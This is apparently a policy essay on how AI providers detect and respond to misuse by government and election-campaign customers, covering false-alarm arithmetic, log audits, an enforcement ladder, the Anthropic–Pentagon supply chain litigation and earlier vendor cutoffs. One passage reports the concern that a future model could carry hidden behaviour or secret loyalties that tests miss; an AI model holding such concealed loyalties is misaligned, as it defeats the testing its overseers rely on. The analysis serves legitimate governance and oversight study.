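Identity checks might have caught some of the others. Operators in Russia and Iran disguised their location because the companies don't serve those countries, and requiring documents could have stopped those who had no convincing foreign ones. But that would enforce the existing country limits and require no special rule for governments. The consultant in Mali could have passed with a genuine identity card. Asking who the client was might have helped, if the consultant had told the truth.

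Some users revealed who they were only after they had access. The Iranian operators repeatedly named their institutions and roles while talking to Claude, and one Chinese user mentioned being an information security officer for the state. A provider can therefore learn from how someone uses the model that it has a government customer, and can then move the account to a stricter tier.

The threat reports provide much less evidence about agencies that declare themselves, and the absence of these agencies from the published cases is weak evidence that they behave well. The reports cover only what the companies detected and chose to publish, and Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases. Many declared agencies use the model under zero-retention terms or on classified networks, where the provider would detect little. Some also have exceptions that allow work that would get another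 customer banned.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 customers, 100 of whom misuse the model. If its detector catches 90 percent of the misusers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 customers, it raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones.

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15 percent

About six out of seven flagged customers have done nothing wrong. At two hours per case, one reviewer would need 1,170 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to check all 585 flags, and would spend roughly 25 of those weeks on innocent customers. The reviewer would also miss ten abusers who were never flagged.

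Actual misuse may be even rarer. If one account in a thousand misuses the model, the same detector raises 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are true. Elections make misuse harder to detect because many people discuss politics for ordinary reasons. Anthropic found that on Election Day in 2026, about 10 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics.

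If the provider suspends every flagged account until someone has reviewed it, a Senate campaign could lose access two weeks before the vote because it asked for forty versions of a letter about flood insurance. Two reviewers who each clear four cases a day would need about 73 working days to get through the queue. Even if they reached the campaign's case after five working days, the campaign would have lost half of its remaining working days, and its opponent would have lost none.

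Campaigns will probably trigger more false alarms than other customers because, like influence operations, they write to large numbers of people about politics. If the detector flagged 20 percent of honest campaigns instead of 5 percent, a provider with 200 honest campaigns would wrongly suspend 40 of them instead of 10.

A provider can avoid most of this harm by not suspending a campaign on a flag alone. In the last month before a vote, a reviewer could look at flagged campaigns within hours and phone the registered contact, if there is one. If the concern is bulk messages, the provider can pause those and let staff keep writing speeches. It might need to act faster if a hacker seems to control the account or if messages with a false polling date are about to go out. The provider also needs to check complaints from outsiders before acting on them, because a rival can make one up. The Chinese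 operators in OpenAI's report filed false complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, sometimes with fabricated evidence.

A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and only 10 percent of the false ones, 81 true and about 50 false alarms remain, so 62 percent are true. But this works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If both react to political writing produced in bulk, the second will mostly confirm the first one's errors.

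Sorting customers into tiers helps too. Suppose 10 percent of the 200 accounts in a high-risk government tier misuse the model. The original detector would correctly flag 18 accounts and wrongly flag 9, so two-thirds of its flags would be right. This is a good argument for heightened screening, since tiers help reviewers see which flags deserve the most attention. The argument holds only if the tiers separate risky customers from safe ones and the provider can see what the risky ones do.

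### Who can check what the provider cannot

Companies are poorly placed to police secret government work, as Forethought argues, so someone else has to do some of the checking. The main candidates are the customer's record-keepers, government inspectors and outside auditors with security clearances.

Logs held by the customer are the easiest to arrange, because the new systems from OpenAI and Anthropic already use them. They can check a government only if the unit being monitored can't edit or delete them, so another office has to control the storage. Thirty days of logs may be enough to spot a hacker, but a government's logs have to be kept much longer, because a journalist may not learn of unlawful surveillance for years. Alerts also have to go to someone outside the unit, such as a court or a legislative committee.

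Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than human officials, because they reason in writing and automatically create records that other AI systems can search. It calls for testing and developing this kind of auditing and adapting it to classified settings, so a provider can't yet assume it will work there.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside US government agencies. They have broad legal access to their agency's records, and many of their staff hold clearances, so they can examine a classified system that the model's maker can't. They need complete logs, staff who understand AI, and the text of the contract, which shows the limits the agency accepted. They also need protection from the officials they investigate. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. The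 defence secretary can also block some audits on national security grounds, though Congress must be told.

A cleared outside auditor is less exposed to the agency's leaders but depends on the government for the clearance. The auditor has to choose which records to read, and a random sample works well against routine misuse. If 1 percent of an agency's sessions are abusive, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one:

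1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only one session in a thousand is abusive, the chance of finding one falls to about 26 percent. The audit would probably miss a few sessions spent compiling a file on one judge. So the auditor should also search the logs for the names of judges, journalists, legislators and opposition candidates, and ask the agency to explain any results.

The auditor must also be allowed to report its findings. Secrecy law may keep the details from the provider, but the contract can give the provider the right to know that the audit took place, how the auditor chose the records and whether the agency broke an agreed limit. A legislative committee with security clearance could receive the full findings.

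These arrangements require institutions that many high-risk customers lack. An interior ministry in a country without independent courts is unlikely to have an inspector who is independent of the minister, or to open its files to a foreign auditor. The provider can still insist on keeping that customer's logs itself and withhold any function that would run where it can't monitor use.

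## Acting when a powerful customer breaks or rejects the rules

Suppose an audit shows that the border police have broken their contract. They agreed to use the model only on people already under investigation, but someone has been running journalists' names through the travel records. The provider has to respond, which means accusing a customer that has the power to arrest people.

### A ladder of responses

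A provider can start with a mild response and move to a harsher one if the first fails. The breach may have an innocent explanation, such as a new analyst not having read the terms. Closing the account at once would also hurt travellers who depend on the service.

| Step | What the provider does | Why it is harder against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks the unit to explain the searches | The unit can call the answer secret |
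| Warning | Names the broken term and sets a deadline | Government lawyers can argue that another clause or law permits the use |
| Narrower access | Cuts the link to the travel records but leaves the letter-sorting tool running | On a classified network the provider may have no switch |
| Suspension | Closes the unit's account until someone outside the unit has investigated | The state can call the suspension a threat to national security |
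| Termination | Ends the contract, with time to move essential work | The state can cancel other contracts or try to compel supply |
| Public notice | Publishes what it cut and which rule the unit broke | Secrecy law may make publication a crime |

For most breaches, the provider should follow these steps in order, because each one leaves a record that justifies the next. But if the police are about to detain the journalists, the provider should cut the link to the travel records before asking questions.

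A retailer that loses its account can complain, sue or buy from a competitor. A government can also use powers unrelated to the contract. It can investigate the company or restrict its products, as the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, citing security reasons. It can stop all its agencies from buying from the company and press its other suppliers to do the same. It can also charge the company's staff with crimes. In a healthy democracy, different officials hold these powers, and some would refuse to use them in a colleague's contract dispute.

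### From ultimatum to designation

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether their contract should keep its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic never accused the Pentagon of breaking a rule. The dispute is the best-documented case of what a state can do to an AI supplier that refuses its demands, largely because of Judge Rita Lin's 59-page August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

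On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

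In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, that barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

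That day, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it provides to other agencies. The Treasury and several other departments followed within a week.

The paperwork came after the announcement. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the danger the company posed. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

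Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Defence procurement law | Supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
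| First decision | Lin blocked the designation and both directives on 26 March | The court refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Early December | Designation no longer in force | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

The Washington judges refused the pause after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two spring decisions left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported.

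### The government's argument

Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines, which would leave the department relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

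He also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

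The government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down, and did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company has no control over deployed models. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes reflecting the company's moral views.

That worry is harder to dismiss, because an army can't use an old model for ever and Anthropic trains each new one. The department tests every version before using it, but tests can miss hidden behaviour such as secret loyalties. But the worry applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. Officials said Anthropic was different because they no longer trusted it.

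*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends that position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful military uses.

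### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Much of her evidence came from officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memo, Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. For two years the Pentagon had accepted the same limits without recording any supply chain concern, and it had cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting.

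She also found that officials should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before they acted. The company could then have corrected the officials' mistake about its access to deployed models.

Lin read the defence procurement law as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures first and to explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress contained no such discussion. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order military suppliers to stop dealing with Anthropic.

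Lin concluded that the security reasons were a pretext. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. Weeks later, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

The judge did not decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, and the department remained free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from someone else. She rejected the separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers, because Anthropic had not argued it well enough. She had no reason to decide whether a supplier may cut off an agency that breaks its terms, since Anthropic had not cut anyone off.

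She also did not rule on the 2018 law. In early September Michael said on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department and the defence industry, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was right about the second designation, which her ruling did not cover.

### The appeals court's broader definition

Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit sided with the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a company can be a supply chain risk under the 2018 law without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and a version that declines some tasks denies the department part of the product's function.

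The majority also disagreed with Lin about why the government acted. In its view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation, so there was no retaliation. It considered any failure to give early notice harmless because Anthropic later saw the evidence and asked Hegseth to reconsider, which he refused to do. But Bot Mutiny reports that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The two rulings are therefore formally compatible, although they give opposite accounts of the government's motive.

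Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", which is listed beside "sabotage", covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable would certainly count as a risk.

If she is right, the ruling affects almost every step of the ladder above. A provider that narrows or suspends a military unit's access, exactly as its contract allows, could give the Pentagon legal grounds to exclude it. The department accepted OpenAI's safety software, which gives OpenAI more direct control than Anthropic had, but the department could later call that software a risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the court turned a protection against foreign spies into a way of coercing suppliers. CCIA is a technology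 trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but its reading of the ruling matches Henderson's.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December the court appears not to have ruled on the request.

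Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's original order but still affects contractors. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

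### Suppliers that cut off a state customer

Three technology companies did cut off state customers in 2025, and none suffered anything like this.

In August of that year the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of its technology harming people in Gaza. After the report, it hired outside lawyers. They did not read the customer's files, but Microsoft's business records supported parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands.

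On 25 September Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit. It kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out within days of the first article and planned to put them in Amazon's cloud. Microsoft lost the revenue from the disabled services and has not published the amount. Continuing to provide them would also have had drawbacks, because employees had been protesting against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military for more than a year.

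Paragon, an Israeli company, sells governments phone spyware called Graphite. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned about 90 people that someone had targeted them with it. Those who went public included Francesco Cancellato, who edits an Italian news site, and activists who rescue migrants at sea. Within a week, newspapers reported that Paragon had ended its Italian contracts, which barred the targeting of journalists and civil society.

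The Italian government disputed that account. In June a parliamentary committee found that the intelligence services had lawfully used Graphite on some of the activists, but found no evidence that they had used it on Cancellato. Paragon said it had offered Italy a way to check whether Graphite had been used on him, and had ended the contracts when Italy declined. Italian officials said that the check would have exposed secret data and that the two sides had ended the contracts together. Days later Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed that Graphite had infected the phone of one of Cancellato's colleagues. Paragon lost its Italian customers, but in August US immigration authorities revived a $2 million contract with the company.

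Cellebrite, also Israeli, makes equipment that extracts data from locked phones. Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used it on journalists' and activists' phones and had then installed spyware on some of them. The authorities dismissed the report. Amnesty later discovered that police had used Cellebrite's tools on a student protester's phone nine days after the report came out.

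In February 2025 Cellebrite said it had stopped "the relevant customers" in Serbia from using its products, but did not name them. The spyware in Amnesty's report was a separate product that Cellebrite could not switch off. Cellebrite has thousands of customers and had revenue of about $400 million in 2024, so it probably lost little revenue by cutting off the Serbian customers.

### What made enforcement possible

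Outsiders exposed the misuse in all three cases. Reporters had sources inside the Israeli military, WhatsApp detected the attacks on its users, and Amnesty examined phones. AI misuse will often leave less evidence for outsiders to find. A journalist can have a laboratory check her phone for spyware, but if a ministry uses a model to summarise everything she has published, nothing on her phone will show it. A provider therefore needs to take leaks and complaints seriously, and to have someone who can compare them with its billing records, as Microsoft did.

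The contracts helped too. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could say it was applying a rule, not condemning a war. Anthropic's contract was also clearly worded, but the Pentagon demanded that the wording be removed. Clear wording is more useful against a customer that has broken a rule than against one that rejects the rule and has the power to insist on its removal.

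Each supplier could also afford to lose the customer. Microsoft cut off services to one unit, and the other two companies could sell to many other governments. Anthropic had many private customers, and its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. But many of those private customers also sold to the US government, which is why Hegseth's order to them was so threatening.

The most important difference is probably that none of the three companies was punishing its own government. Italy and Serbia could refuse to buy from an Israeli company again, but they could not easily damage its business elsewhere. The Pentagon could act against Anthropic's offices, staff and customers. Providers will therefore probably enforce their rules more readily against foreign agencies than against agencies at home. This is unfair to the foreign agencies and leaves the home government the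 least restrained.

Independent courts narrowed that gap. Lin's injunction stopped the boycott and preserved Anthropic's civilian government business for months. The D.C. Circuit helped the company much less. A supplier in a country where the president can dismiss judges can expect no help from the courts.

It also matters whether the customer can replace the provider. If it can, a suspension won't leave hospitals or troops without a system, so the provider can act sooner. But the customer can then carry on with another provider, as Unit 8200 apparently did. If the provider is irreplaceable, its refusal has more effect, and the state has more reason to force it to supply the system. Hegseth made both threats to Anthropic, saying that he had many other vendors and that he might force it to supply Claude.

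### Protecting a supplier that enforces its rules

The easiest way for a provider to protect itself is to publish the rules and the ladder in advance, so that it can show it did not invent a rule for one customer or one president. Lin concluded that the sudden alarm about Anthropic's limits was not genuine, partly because the limits were long-standing. But their history did not prevent the designation or affect how the appeals court read the 2018 law.

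A provider could also let an independent panel decide whether a government customer has broken its contract. For the border police, the panel might include a former judge, a retired police commander and an engineer, with security clearances where the work is secret. A minister would find it harder to dismiss their finding as the ideology of a few executives. The panel should rule only on what the customer has already done. If it could approve operations in advance, a commander would have the same complaint Michael had about calling Anthropic in real time. A government can still refuse to give the panel evidence, as Italy did when Paragon offered a check, so the contract should let the provider keep a suspension in place until the customer cooperates.

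If the leading AI providers all adopted the same terms, such as a refusal to help with mass surveillance, a government could no longer threaten to buy elsewhere and would gain little by punishing one of them. But competitors who agree on terms for a customer may break antitrust law, even if the customer is a government and their cause is political. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city paid them more. A court might treat AI companies more leniently because limits on surveillance are not a price, but antitrust law would still be a serious concern.

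It would be safer for an outside standards body to publish model terms and for each provider to decide alone whether to use them. Companies may also lobby together for a law. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint plan, though that means asking one part of the government for permission to restrain another. Gantt's complaint about private firms regulating the state also becomes a stronger democratic objection if the firms act as a bloc and voters can't turn to a competitor.

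The strongest protection would be a statute. Congress could adopt Henderson's reading and limit supply chain risks under the 2018 law to deceptive or subversive acts. It could specify that openly refusing or enforcing a contract term is never enough for a designation. It could also require notice before a designation except in a real emergency, forbid pressure on a supplier's private customers, and let the supplier recover its losses. Existing US law protects contractors' employees from employer retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, but that doesn't help a company whose customer is punishing it.

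Such a law should leave agencies free to buy from someone else, because a defence ministry shouldn't have to keep a supplier whose terms it can't accept. Lin respected that freedom in the ruling. But an agency can also punish a company by not buying from it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's boycott by quietly declining to renew contracts with companies that ignored it. Nobody would have to sign an order, so a court would have little to review. A statute could require agencies that drop a supplier soon after a dispute to record their reasons, so that an inspector general could at least examine them.

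### Cutting off a candidate before an election

A campaign doesn't control regulators or prosecutors, but its candidate may soon do so. Facebook suspended President Trump's accounts in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and he sued that July. In January 2025, days after he returned to office, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to pay $25 million to settle. A provider that remembers this may go easy on whoever leads the polls. The best defence is a rule that applies equally to every candidate, whatever their polling. The favourite should lose access to a chatbot for any breach that would lead the provider to cut off a candidate with 2 percent support.

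Suppose the leading candidate's chatbot starts giving voters in one county the wrong election date ten days before the vote. The provider should switch off the chatbot's answers about voting within the hour and call the campaign. If it can't block only those answers, it should pause the chatbot but leave the campaign's speechwriting and email accounts running. The campaign can probably fix the fault the same day by sending all voting questions to the county election office. Closing every account would punish the candidate far out of proportion to the error, and many voters would think the company was taking sides.

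If the campaign disputes the decision with ten days left before the election, it needs a ruling within about a day. Facebook referred Trump's suspension to its Oversight Board, an outside panel that the company set up and funds. The board upheld the suspension in May, four months after it began, but criticised Facebook for setting no end date. A review that long would take up most of a general election campaign.

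A provider can manage a one-day appeal if it prepares before the campaign season starts. It could recruit a panel of one former election official from each major party, chaired by a judge, and keep them on call for the last two months before the election. The provider would send the panel the evidence and the exact rule within three hours, and the campaign would have until that evening to respond. If the panel missed its deadline, the provider would restore the chatbot but keep voting questions blocked. The campaign is unlikely to get a faster remedy from a court, since no general law obliges the provider to serve it.

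A provider should be more cautious about publicly announcing a violation by a campaign than one by a ministry. An announcement that the favourite has broken an AI company's rules could move more votes than the chatbot did, and the harm would be worse if the panel reversed the decision two days later. The provider could require the campaign to send the correct date to everyone who received the wrong one, and wait until the polls close to publish its own account. If the campaign goes public first, the provider should release the rule, the evidence and the panel's ruling together, because otherwise voters would have only the campaign's version.
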